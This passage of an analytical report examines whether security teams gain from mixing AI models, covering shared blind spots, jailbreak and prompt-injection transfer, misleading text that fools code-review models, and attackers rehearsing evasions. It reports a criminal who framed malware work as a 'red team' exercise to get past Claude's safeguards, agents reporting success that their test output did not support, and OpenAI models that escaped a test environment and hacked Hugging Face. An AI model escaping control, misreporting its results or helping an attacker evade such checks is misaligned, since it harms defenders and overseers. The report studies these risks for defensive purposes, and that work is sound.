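Echo sells a product that runs several models, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The 121 issues are only potential flaws. Mitchell reports that the models rated 55 of them High or Critical, and that automated testing confirmed 31 at High severity.

Some of the disagreement was about judgement rather than detection. GLM-5.3 rated one issue Critical and Mythos rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo's tests put it at Low. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently detected the issue before dismissing it, which a customer might fix with a different instruction, whereas a true blind spot would be harder to fix.

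Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, found a similar lack of agreement in a smaller test. Its *AI Experiment Notes* describes giving one program to three ordinary commercial models, which reported 15, 13 and 13 issues that only partly matched. The first model's total was higher partly because it split similar problems into separate findings, so counting the overlap requires someone to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. The models' safety controls also blocked some of their output, so a defender could miss a flaw that the model is capable of finding.

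Models also raise different false alarms. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models the activity logs of Windows and Linux machines from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models each, and 19 came from four or more. In 18 of those 19, the models relied heavily on the names of files or tasks. For example, they flagged a harmless script called "login_keys_64bit.bat".

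Requiring two models to agree would therefore remove many false alarms, but the false-alarm results are weak evidence about missed attacks. Anand and colleagues didn't compare missed attacks in the same way, because a model that misses an attack usually produces nothing to compare.

### Whether two runs of one model agree any better

Echo's split of 100, 20 and 1 is close to what chance would produce. Suppose the code contained 300 flaws that any of the three models could recognise, and each model reported a random 16% of them, or 48. On average, about 102 flaws would appear on one list, 19 on two and one on all three. The models in this example have identical abilities, so three searches by a single model could give the same result if each found only a small, random share of the flaws it could recognise.

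Even a single model's results vary a lot from run to run. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, with the small model GPT-5 mini. Together the scans produced 243 findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The scans all started from the same list of suspicious places in the code, and nearly all the variation came from the model changing its verdict on them. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three attempts, although one of Google's Gemini models came close.

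Models seem to report well-established flaws more consistently than marginal ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran several models five times each on small JavaScript programs. Of the models' reports that matched a finding from Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of their other reports. Half of those other reports appeared in only one run. If they include many false alarms, as seems likely, a study that doesn't filter them out will make models look more different than they are.

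Still, the findings of two models appear to differ more than those of two runs of one model. One way to measure the overlap between two lists of findings is to divide the number on both by the number on either. Echo's figures give an average of about 9% for two of its models, while two runs of GPT-5 mini in the Pillow scans gave about 60%. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of models and agent software twice each on a real product's code, and found overlaps of 35% to 83% between two runs of the same model. The gap is large, though part of it could be due to differences in the code and tools these studies used.

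*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing ten inexpensive models on the same 95 publicly known flaws with the same tools. Four runs of the best model found 65 of the flaws, while one run each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Switching models therefore found only three more flaws, but the other three models were weaker than the best one, so models of equal quality might have found more. Mixing models also cost less. Twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the four runs of the best model cost $128.

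The advantage of mixing models looks much larger in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, which tested 50 models ten times each on 50 known flaws. Finding at least 45 of the flaws with 80% reliability cost $41 with repeated runs of the strongest model and less than $1 with a mix of cheap ones. But the researchers deliberately chose flaws that models sometimes find and sometimes miss, so the test excluded flaws that no model ever finds, the kind that would worry critics of monoculture most.

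These findings support a modest case for mixing models. A defender who has run one model once can gain a lot from a second run, and somewhat more if that run uses a different model. Much of the apparent benefit of diversity in single-run comparisons probably comes from the extra run rather than the change of model.

### Flaws that every model misses

A bigger problem with the studies of open search is that they count only flaws that some model reported. If Echo's three projects contained another thousand flaws that no current model can recognise, the split would still be 100, 20 and 1.

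Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake from how often they catch the same fish again. One standard formula for three rounds of fishing is:

fish never caught ≈ 2/3 × (fish caught once)² / (2 × fish caught twice)

The overlap between the findings of Echo's three models gives an estimate of about 167 undiscovered flaws. If half of the 100 issues that only one model reported aren't real flaws, the estimate falls to about 42. It rises if each model specialises in different flaws, because fewer flaws are then reported by more than one model. Any formula of this kind estimates only how many findable flaws the models happened to overlook, so it can't measure their shared blind spot, the flaws that none of them can find.

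Researchers can count shared misses directly if they have a list of flaws from another source. In HoF-Bench, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and no model found another 11, even with four runs each. These misses are far from independent. If each model had missed flaws independently at its own observed rate, the chance of all ten missing a particular flaw would be about 1 in 3,000, and the expected number of flaws missed by all ten would be close to zero.

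Much of this is because some flaws are harder to find. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in programs written in C, the language of much basic internet software, while 18 of the 21 that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP. But language doesn't explain everything, because the typical model found 31% of the 45 C flaws, and ten independent models with that success rate would together miss about one of them rather than nine. Simecek and colleagues also told the models which files to examine, so the models were less likely to miss a flaw by looking in the wrong place.

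It's hard to know what share of real flaws all the models would miss. AISLE, the security company that ran the study, took the 95 flaws from its public record of those its own AI system had discovered. That list can't include flaws that no AI tool has found, so the real share could be higher. But none of the ten models was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might find many of the 11 that they all missed.

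A shared blind spot can come to light when another model finds what the others missed, as Mythos Preview did with a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a test in which five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each had eight attempts to find the flaw in the file that contained it. None gave a completely correct answer. One model named the right function all eight times, but only once as its main finding. If these five had been the best models in the world, comparing only their findings would not have revealed the bug.

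The attack-investigation study has some evidence that missed attacks can overlap too. One of its tests had 19 instances of lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one machine to get into another. The five models detected 3, 7, 1, 1 and 6 of them. That adds up to 18, so a security team using all five would have missed at least one instance, even if no two models detected the same one. If the models' misses were independent, all five would miss the same six or so instances on average. The models' false alarms, however, rarely coincided.

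Results are similar for fixing flaws. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) gave 14 models faulty Java functions and tested whether their repairs stopped the problem. The models overlapped heavily in which of the 15 real flaws they fixed. Nearly all of them fixed certain flaws, such as an endless loop that needed one extra check, and none fixed certain others. This is weak evidence about today's products, because the models were no newer than GPT-4o's generation and had a single attempt with no access to the rest of the program. But it suggests that a backup model may fail on the same repair as the first.

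### Why the results can all hold

These findings conflict less than they seem to. On an exam, every model has to answer every question, so a gap that two models share will show up in both sets of answers. In an open search, each model selects where to look and what to report, so two models' findings can differ even if they share the same gap.

The measured overlap between models also depends on whether researchers count false alarms or misses. Two models seldom raise the same false alarm because each could flag any file or event, but they miss the same attack whenever neither reports it. Models can therefore share few false alarms and still miss many of the same attacks. Adding models could reduce the number of false alarms a team has to read without reducing the number of attacks that go unreported.

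The age of the models is a less convincing explanation. The exam and forecasting studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, while Echo used some of the strongest models of late 2026. If errors become more alike as models improve, the newer models' errors should have overlapped more. The difference between answering set questions and searching freely probably affected the overlap more than model improvement did.

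The software around a model can also create a blind spot. Galea Curmi and Wilde used a scanner that first selects promising files with simple pattern-matching rules, about 150 files here, and then has a model investigate them. All 24 set-ups would miss a flaw in a file that the rules skipped, whichever company's model they used. Within the selected files, the models complemented each other. Together they found 265 confirmed flaws, and the most productive set-up found only 60% of these in its two runs. Only 14% of the flaws were found by just one model, far below Echo's 83%, but with so many set-ups, each flaw had many more chances to be found again.

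The same study partly shows how much a security product adds to the model inside it. Better instructions and a map of how the code fits together raised the value of a small model's findings by 86%, but raised the value of findings from GPT-5.5, the strongest model, by only 2%. If this holds more widely, products that run on the same top model may differ less in what they find than their vendors suggest. However, GPT-5.5 could have found different flaws of similar total value with this help, and a scanner's map of the code isn't the same as a vendor's private data about a customer's network.

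### What a decisive study would measure

A better study would start with a list of flaws compiled without AI models. People could plant some, and others could be unpublished flaws found by human researchers or conventional tools, so that no model could have learned about them in training. Each model would then search the same code several times with the same budget.

The most useful comparison would be between two runs of one model and one run each of two models. Suppose a single run of either model misses 30% of the flaws, two runs of the same model both miss 24%, and runs of two different models both miss 18%. A second run then reduces the misses by 6 percentage points, and using another company's model for that run reduces them by 6 more. If the two models' misses were independent, only 9% of the flaws would get past both, so the gap between 18% and 9% would show how much of the potential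 benefit was lost to shared errors.

After the search, the researchers could show each model the exact function containing a flaw it missed. If the model recognises the flaw, it either had not looked there or had changed its verdict, and more searching would help. If it fails every time, it has a blind spot. Comparing models only on these blind spots would come much closer to measuring what monoculture critics worry about. The study should also report results separately for each kind of flaw and programming language, because two models can look alike just by finding the same easy flaws.

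The same design would work for detecting attacks, but it would need far more cases. In a test of 1,000 attacks, the two defenders in the earlier example, which each miss 2% of attacks with a correlation of 0.2, would have only about four misses in common. Telling a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.3 would take many thousands of attacks, more than most public collections of security logs contain. Vendors that process alerts for thousands of customers could probably assemble that many, and could run a second model on old cases without changing what customers see.

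## Whether one evasion works on many models

Two models that rarely miss the same attacks in ordinary tests could still share a gap that an attacker could find. In the earlier example, each model independently missed 2% of attacks, so both missed the same attack only 0.04% of the time. A test with 1,000 malicious scripts would probably include none that both missed. But an attacker needs only one script that gets past both models, and if they wrote a million versions and the same rates applied, about 400 would.

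Conversely, models that make many of the same ordinary mistakes may react differently to an evasion that exploits a quirk of one of them. Overlap in ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how many models an evasion will work on, and researchers have to test that directly.

An evasion that works on one model can also work on another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* reports that Szegedy and colleagues observed this in 2014, and that by 2023 other researchers had shown it in language models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang (2025) found that inputs made using older code models fooled newer language models for code in up to 64% of cases.

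### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

A transfer rate describes how widely a single attack works across models. An attacker who can use three attacks cares more about how many different models they break in total. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October 2026, proposes a measure of this called systemic adversarial robustness (SAR).

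Take a pool of M models and a starting input, such as a harmful request that they should all refuse. An attack x is any permitted change to that input, and C(x) is the set of models that the attack breaks. For a chosen share s of the pool, SAR is the smallest number of different attacks that together break at least that share, divided by the number of models:

SAR(s) = (1/M) × min { |V| : the sets C(x), for all x in V, together contain at least s × M models }

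Here V is a collection of attacks and |V| is how many it contains.

For example, suppose a pool has eight models. No attack breaks all eight, but one breaks five and a second breaks the other three. Two attacks are enough to break the whole pool, so its SAR is 2/8, or 0.25. An attacker who only wants to break half the pool can stop after the first attack, so the SAR for half the pool is 1/8. If every model needed its own attack, the SAR for the whole pool would be 8/8, or 1.

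Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this difference, because an attacker can break every model in both pools. Doing so takes two evasions in one pool and eight in the other. If each evasion costs $1 million to find, the attacker would spend $2 million on the first pool and $8 million on the second.

SAR is an imperfect measure of the risk to defenders. It counts models rather than customers, so breaking a model with 60% of the market counts the same as breaking one with 1%. The paper also sets SAR to 1 when no collection of attacks reaches the target share. When the target is full coverage, a pool with one unbreakable model therefore gets the same score as a pool in which every model needs a different attack. Scores from pools of different sizes are also hard to compare, because a pool of eight can't score below 1/8 while a pool of twenty can score 1/20.

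### Why a failed search doesn't prove safety

Finding the fewest attacks that break enough of the models is a version of set cover, a classic problem in computer science, where each attack covers the models it breaks. No known method solves every large set cover problem quickly, but with eight models the problem is easy, since an attack can break only 255 different combinations of them. It is harder to find out which of those combinations some attack can break, because there are far too many possible attacks to try.

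The researchers therefore use a greedy search. They look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken enough. This can take more attacks than necessary. Suppose the goal is to break eight models. One attack breaks four of them, a second breaks the other four, and a third breaks five, three from the first group and two from the second. The greedy search picks the third attack first and then needs both of the others, so it uses three attacks when two would do.

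There is a limit to this error. Let k be the true minimum, n the number of models to break, and a the share of the best possible result that every search is sure to achieve. For example, a is 0.5 if a search may return an attack that breaks three models when another would break six. The greedy search then reports at most:

k × (1 + ln(n) / a)

For eight models, the reported number is at most about 3.1 times the true number with a perfect search (a = 1), and at most about 5.2 times with a = 0.5.

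Nobody can observe *a*, because that would require knowing the best attack that the search missed. Nobody can guarantee a minimum value for it in general either, because a fast search with such a guarantee, even for a single model, could also prove that a model has no gap, and there is no known fast way to do that.

The reported SAR can therefore be too high but not too low. A high score may mean that the models share few weaknesses, or only that the testers' search missed them. Comparing two pools of models using the same search is more informative than either score alone, provided the search works about equally well on both.

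### Whether a shared teacher spreads weaknesses

Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model learns the stronger model's answers, including the wrong ones, so models distilled from the same one might have the same blind spots.

The researchers first tested this on three pools of 20 small models that recognise handwritten digits. In the low-diversity pool, the models differed only in their random starting values. The medium-diversity pool also varied the training data and training method, and the high-diversity pool varied the models' design as well. When an attack could change an image only slightly, the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained higher when larger changes were allowed. This isn't encouraging for defenders who want to mix today's leading models, because the paper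 describes them as having nearly identical kinds of design.

The researchers then trained the 20 high-diversity models on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher. Breaking 85% of the pool took substantially fewer attacks after this training, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a shared teacher creates shared weaknesses, because the models hadn't become individually easier to break.

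The main experiments used language models and 100 harmful requests. An attack broke a model if it produced an answer that another AI model classified as harmful. The researchers measured each pool, trained its members on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and measured it again. They then did the same with text from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the mean number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool:

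| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

When the search never broke every model, the researchers counted one attack for each model in the pool, so the means include some failed searches.

Breaking half a pool was much easier. For the pool of eight, it took about 2.0 attacks on average with the original models and 1.4 after both rounds of distillation. For the pool of six, it took about 1.2 at the start and 1.0 at the end. By this measure, the models weren't very diverse even before they shared a teacher.

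Training with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher caused most of the damage in the pool of eight, and training with Claude caused most of it in the pool of six, so neither teacher is clearly worse. The Claude training was always done second, so its effect is hard to separate from that of more training.

A lower SAR can also mean that each model has become weaker, rather than that the models share more weaknesses. The researchers examined this in a third pool, which had ten small models. During distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks on single models that fail, fell by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training. The researchers conclude that SAR is a more sensitive sign of risk to the whole pool than individual robustness.

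But some of the gap between 15.0% and 5.3% could be arithmetic. Suppose every attack has an independent 30% chance of breaking each model. Each attack then leaves 70% of the remaining models unbroken, and it takes about 5.3 attacks to reduce the unbroken share to 15%. If individual robustness falls by 5.3%, from 70% to 66.3%, it takes about 4.6 attacks. That is a drop of 13%, even though the models have no weaknesses in common before or after. The real experiment measured individual robustness differently, so this example doesn't explain the result away, but it shows that SAR can fall faster than individual robustness without any increase in shared weaknesses. A useful control would give the same models an equal amount of training from ten different teachers.

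These tests also measured whether models refuse harmful requests, whereas a defensive model has to recognise attacks. Developers usually teach a model to refuse late in its training, and further training can easily weaken that behaviour. Recognising malicious code depends more on what a model knows, and distillation from a strong teacher might well improve that ability. The percentages in the table therefore can't serve as estimates for security products.

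Another limitation is that the models were open-weight and fairly small, and the researchers had full access to their internals, which outsiders don't have for an API-only model. The pool of six started from models without safety training, which is an odd baseline for testing refusals. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the second teacher was Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5.

Still, the digit experiment gives defenders a reason to ask where a backup model came from. A hospital might buy a cheap second scanner from another company without knowing that its model was trained on the outputs of the first scanner's model. An attacker who gets past the first scanner may then have a better chance of getting past the second than the hospital would expect from two different brands.

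### Transfer between leading models

Two studies from 2026 measured how well attacks transfer between much stronger models, and their results differ widely. Both examined attackers trying to misuse an AI agent, not models that detect attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to take over AI agents through outside material the agents read, such as emails and web pages. The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

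How often an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had beaten first. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25–64% of the time on other weak models but never on Opus 4.5. Nearly identical versions of one text succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

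If evasions of defensive models behave the same way, an attacker who can beat the best model can beat most of the others with less extra effort. In the earlier worked model, transfer above about 58% cancelled the deterrent effect of using five models, and the range of 44–81% includes that threshold. A weak backup model would do little against an attacker who can beat the main model, though a strong backup could stop many attackers who can beat only weak models.

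These transfer rates may be somewhat too high. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, so some of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may have started out as attacks on other models. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found much less transfer. People competing for prizes had tried to make an AI payment agent send money to recipients that its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke replayed 2,809 of their attempts on 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from eight developers. When the models received the attacker's whole series of messages, 73 attempts beat at least one model. Of these, 33 beat one, 28 beat two, and none beat more than five. These counts imply that an attempt that beat one model had about a 9% chance of beating any other given model.

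An idea for an evasion can work on more models than any single wording of it. Together, 103 closely related attempts succeeded against seven of the 14 models, but none succeeded against the other seven.

The finding of low transfer is uncertain because successes were rare and each attempt ran only once per setting. Some of the 73 successes may have been lucky and might not have worked a second time, even on the same model. Uchibeke's company develops the payment check that the benchmark also tested, but this is a weaker reason for caution because it isn't obvious that low transfer helps to sell it.

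Differences in how the attacks were developed and selected may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Competitors in the first could see how a model responded, revise an attack and try again, and the rerun included only attacks that had already succeeded. Uchibeke replayed everything people had written for a different agent, without adapting it to each new model. A patient attacker who can test an evasion in private before using it resembles the competitors in the first study. The 9% figure is probably a better guide to what happens when criminals copy an old attack and send it to everyone.

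### Code reviewers that react to the same text

Code review is closer to a defender's real work, because a reviewer that wrongly approves a change lets a flaw into the product. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same pieces of code and varied only the surrounding text, which had no effect on whether the code had a flaw. This text described who wrote the code, framed the reviewer's task, or reported what an earlier check had found, in either reassuring or alarming terms.

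For each model, Shahriar and colleagues took the difference between the number of flaws it caught with alarming text and the number it caught with reassuring text, then divided that by the number it caught with neutral text. Across the models, this averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier check and 18.4% for the author.

The wording of the task pushed all eight models in the same direction, so they share this weakness. The other two kinds of text had the opposite effect on some models. GPT 5.2, for example, caught fewer flaws when told that an earlier check had found the code vulnerable. An attacker who relied on one of these effects without knowing which model the defender used might make detection more likely.

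Alarming text didn't make the models better at telling safe code from flawed code. When it led them to catch more flaws, false alarms also rose by almost the same amount. The models had only become more willing to call code vulnerable, and they often gave the wrong reason.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They used the same combination of surrounding text for all eight models, without tuning it to any of them. The five open-weight models then missed 75% to 97% of the flaws they had caught before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 16%, GPT 5.2 missed 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 45%.

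These rates don't show whether the models missed the same flaws, which matters to a defender who uses several models. Of the flaws that all three commercial models had caught before, about 2% would get past all three if the new misses were independent, and about 16% if they overlapped as much as possible. The study also used short functions and a simulated review system, whereas a real product may see the whole program and run other checks.

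Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested review agents that could search the surrounding project. They reversed real security fixes to bring back the original flaws, and submitted about 1,000 of these changes with misleading descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted best, followed by GLM-5. The other five agents did considerably worse, and with some descriptions the weaker ones rejected fewer than 35% of the changes.

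The agents' weak spots only partly overlapped. One style of description cut Grok Code Fast's rejection rate to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash still rejected 80% of the changes. GLM-5 wrongly approved some changes under its worst description, but it rejected more than 80% of them when the same code came with a different description. The agent could recognise the problem, so these failures aren't blind spots in the strict sense. But Melo and colleagues tested each description once and didn't let an attacker learn from rejections, so a persistent attacker might do better against the strongest agents.

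More recent models still have some of this weakness. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested models from four vendors by giving them notes about the code, some true and some false. Of the seven models in the main replication, six gave more weight to false assurances that code was safe than to false alarms. In four of the seven, the share of real flaws caught was 13 to 19 percentage points lower with false assurances than with true notes about the same code. Kimi K2.6 hardly reacted to either kind of false note. But they also cite a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

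Defenders can reduce a weakness like this without waiting for a better model. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that after the surrounding text was removed, reviewers caught all the relevant flaws they had missed because of it. Removing the text also takes away some useful information, such as what the change is meant to do. Liu and Gao instead had the model check each note against the code in a separate step. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy from 54% to 66%, though the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. Telling a model to be sceptical was less reliable. The most promising instruction worked well in a first test, but the result failed to replicate.

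## Whether attackers can rehearse against the defender's model

Rehearsal means testing an attack against a copy of the defence before using it on a target. Attackers have good reason to rehearse, because attacks that people refine against a model's responses seem to work on more models than old attacks copied unchanged. Rehearsal is much easier against some kinds of model than others.

### Private tests and watched tests

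If a hospital's security product uses an unmodified open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and test as many versions of a malicious script as the budget allows without anyone seeing the failures. The attacker can also read the model's internal calculations to learn which changes push it towards a wrong answer, which usually takes far fewer tries than guessing. The attacker can't download the vendor's prompt, its private detection rules or its data about the hospital, so the test exactly reproduces only the model and not the whole product.

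With an API-only model, every test passes through the provider's servers. The provider can log requests, limit them, close suspicious accounts and change the model without notice.

An attacker can still buy an ordinary account or use a stolen one. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the British security company Sophos, reports that criminals trade access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokers. An attacker can also practise on a similar open-weight model and hope that the evasion transfers. Or the attacker can buy the security product the hospital uses, which is a better test than the model alone because it includes the vendor's prompt and rules.

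A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a provider's monitoring could raise an attacker's costs. Suppose one version of a script in 1,000 gets past the model, so an attacker needs about 1,000 tries to find one. At one cent per try, the search costs $10 on a private copy of the model. On a hosted model, suppose each try carries a 1% chance that the provider closes the account. Each account has about a 9% chance of lasting until the attacker succeeds, so the attacker needs about 11 accounts. Using stolen keys at $50 each, those accounts would cost about $550. If each account required a $20,000 fake company that could pass an identity check, they would cost about $220,000.

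Monitoring does much less to stop rehearsal if the provider rarely recognises it. If each try had a one in 10,000 chance of getting the account closed, an attacker would usually need only one account. Rehearsal may well be hard to recognise, because an attacker who asks whether a script looks malicious sends much the same request as a security company. A long series of slightly different versions of one file would look suspicious, but the attacker could spread them over several accounts.

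Changing the model also helps less than it might seem, because an attacker can test an old evasion against the new version with a single request and needs to search for another only if the old one fails.

### The malware laboratory of 2026

The best public evidence that attackers rehearse is the case GAO lists under June 2026, whose description matches an operation Sophos found in May. In that operation, about a dozen AI agents, coordinated through a commercial coding assistant, wrote malware and tested it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The attacker also kept a machine without any such product for comparison. The operation produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques.

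Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* stresses that people still directed the work and reviewed the results. The agents mainly sped up the work, cutting weeks of testing to days. The agents reported a high failure rate at first and almost universal success later, but the recorded test output didn't clearly support the later claim, and Sophos couldn't explain the discrepancy. But the operator was a real criminal, whom Sophos linked to ransomware and data theft.

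The rehearsal exposed the attacker because one of the attacker's machines had registered under a Sophos customer's account, and Sophos's product raised alerts about the files on it. So a vendor whose product reports back can sometimes catch an attacker practising. Testing against a downloaded model would have raised no alerts. The attacker could have disconnected the test machine from the internet, but a product that relies on a hosted model can't reach the model offline, so the test would have been less realistic.

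The case is less reassuring about AI providers. The agent that set the rules for the others ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an API-only model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* reports that Sophos thinks the attacker called the project a "red team" exercise (an authorised test attack) partly to get past Claude's safeguards. If so, a false description was enough to keep a hosted model working on malware.

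The attacker was testing against products that monitor individual computers, and there is no sign that the tests targeted a leading language model. The case therefore shows that criminals rehearse against commercial defences, but it provides little evidence of how hard it is to find a gap in Claude or GPT.

Nobody knows how common such laboratories are. Sophos could study this one only because the attacker left the framework on a machine it could examine, and the company believes AI helps with more attacks than any vendor can prove. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks analysed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. This is decent evidence that most AI-assisted malware isn't very dangerous yet, but weaker evidence about rehearsal, because such a count can include only malware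 that somebody has recognised, and the best-rehearsed attacks are the most likely to be missed.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Attackers can also study a closed model if the vendor installs it on customers' computers. The antivirus product Cylance PROTECT used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber, announced a simple change to malicious files that made the product accept most of them as harmless, without rewriting the malware.

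Estimates of the bypass's success rate vary. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that it worked with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the official record of the flaw, gives a reported rate of about 85% and Cylance's own estimate of 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker with a few malicious programs to try would soon find one that worked.

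The analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week altogether. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the researchers wanted to test the idea of relying purely on AI, and that they chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, which was harder to obtain. Limiting access evidently deters some people, at least when an easier target will do.

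Cylance learned of the bypass on 18 July, the day the researchers published it, and issued a fix on 21 July. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features of a file counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It installed automatically on customers' machines, which is a point in favour of central repair.

However, the CERT Coordination Center doubted that the fix had solved the general problem. It expected the fix to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade the model. It also thought the researchers' method of studying Cylance would probably work on other machine-learning products. Ashkenazy expected that solving the problem would require retraining the model to rely much less on the kind of information the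 researchers had exploited, which takes far longer than sending out a new virus signature.

The Cylance example applies only partly to today's models. Ashkenazy and Zini could reverse-engineer Cylance's model because a copy came with the product. The buyer of a product that sends requests to Claude gets only Claude's answers, with no copy of the model. But security products also often include smaller models that run on the customer's own machine, and attackers can study those about as easily as they could Cylance's.

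### The case for open weights

An incident in July 2026 showed one of the most practical reasons for defenders to want a model they can run themselves. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test environment, were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff sent records of the attack to leading hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

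Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Running it locally also meant that the stolen credentials mentioned in the records never had to leave the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable local model before they need one, but adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. SANS, a security training organisation, gives investigators similar advice.

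A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms. depthfirst's *Why Defenders Can’t Bet on One Model* describes how, within a few months, one of the most advanced cybersecurity models became available only to selected organisations, began to behave differently depending on who was asking and why, and then became inaccessible because of export controls. depthfirst sells a product that switches between models, so it benefits if customers worry about such changes, but the worry is reasonable for a hospital that can't operate safely without its defender.

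Open weights don't remove political risk. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. China proposed its own rules in October, and *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Nobody can delete the copies that defenders already have, but a law could make using them illegal or cut off new versions.

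Defenders can also train an open-weight model further on their own data, so attackers may face a different version at each defender. Cisco, which publishes open-weight security models, lists transparency and this flexibility among their benefits. Independent researchers can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as an attacker can, and might report a gap before criminals exploit it. But everyone who runs a copy would still have to install the repaired version.

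Supporters of openness can also cite the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A good cipher meets this standard because its key is easy to hide and replace. A defensive model has no such key, and its blind spots are in its weights, so publishing the weights gives an attacker what is needed to find them. Private training, rules or local data can serve as a key, but only if they change which attacks get through.

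The argument that attackers have open models anyway is weaker, because having some open-weight model isn't the same as having the very model the hospital uses. DJ Sampath, who leads Cisco's AI software group, made the argument to VentureBeat when explaining why Cisco wants to give strong models to as many defenders as possible. It's a good reason not to leave defenders with worse tools than criminals.

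### The case for restricted access

AI companies restrict access to their strongest cyber models mainly to stop criminals from using them in attacks. The restrictions also make it harder, but not impossible, for attackers to rehearse against the models defenders use.

Supporters call this strategy differential access. The developer first assesses how much damage the model could do if misused. It then decides which defenders to help, based on how safely they could use the model and how much everyone else depends on them. A company that maintains widely used software would rank above a small shop. Models with modest abilities can go to everybody, more dangerous ones to vetted users, and the most dangerous to a select few. In one strict version, only the operator uses the model, staging realistic attacks on organisations that want to test their defences.

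Supporters accept that determined attackers will eventually get similar abilities, from open-weight models slightly behind the best, from theft or from their own research. They also warn that shutting out defenders along with criminals would make things worse. They hope to gain time for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, an individual who wants the Blue tier needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, according to OpenAI. Only organisations can apply for the Red tier. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from network addresses on an approved list. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user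 asks for something high-risk.

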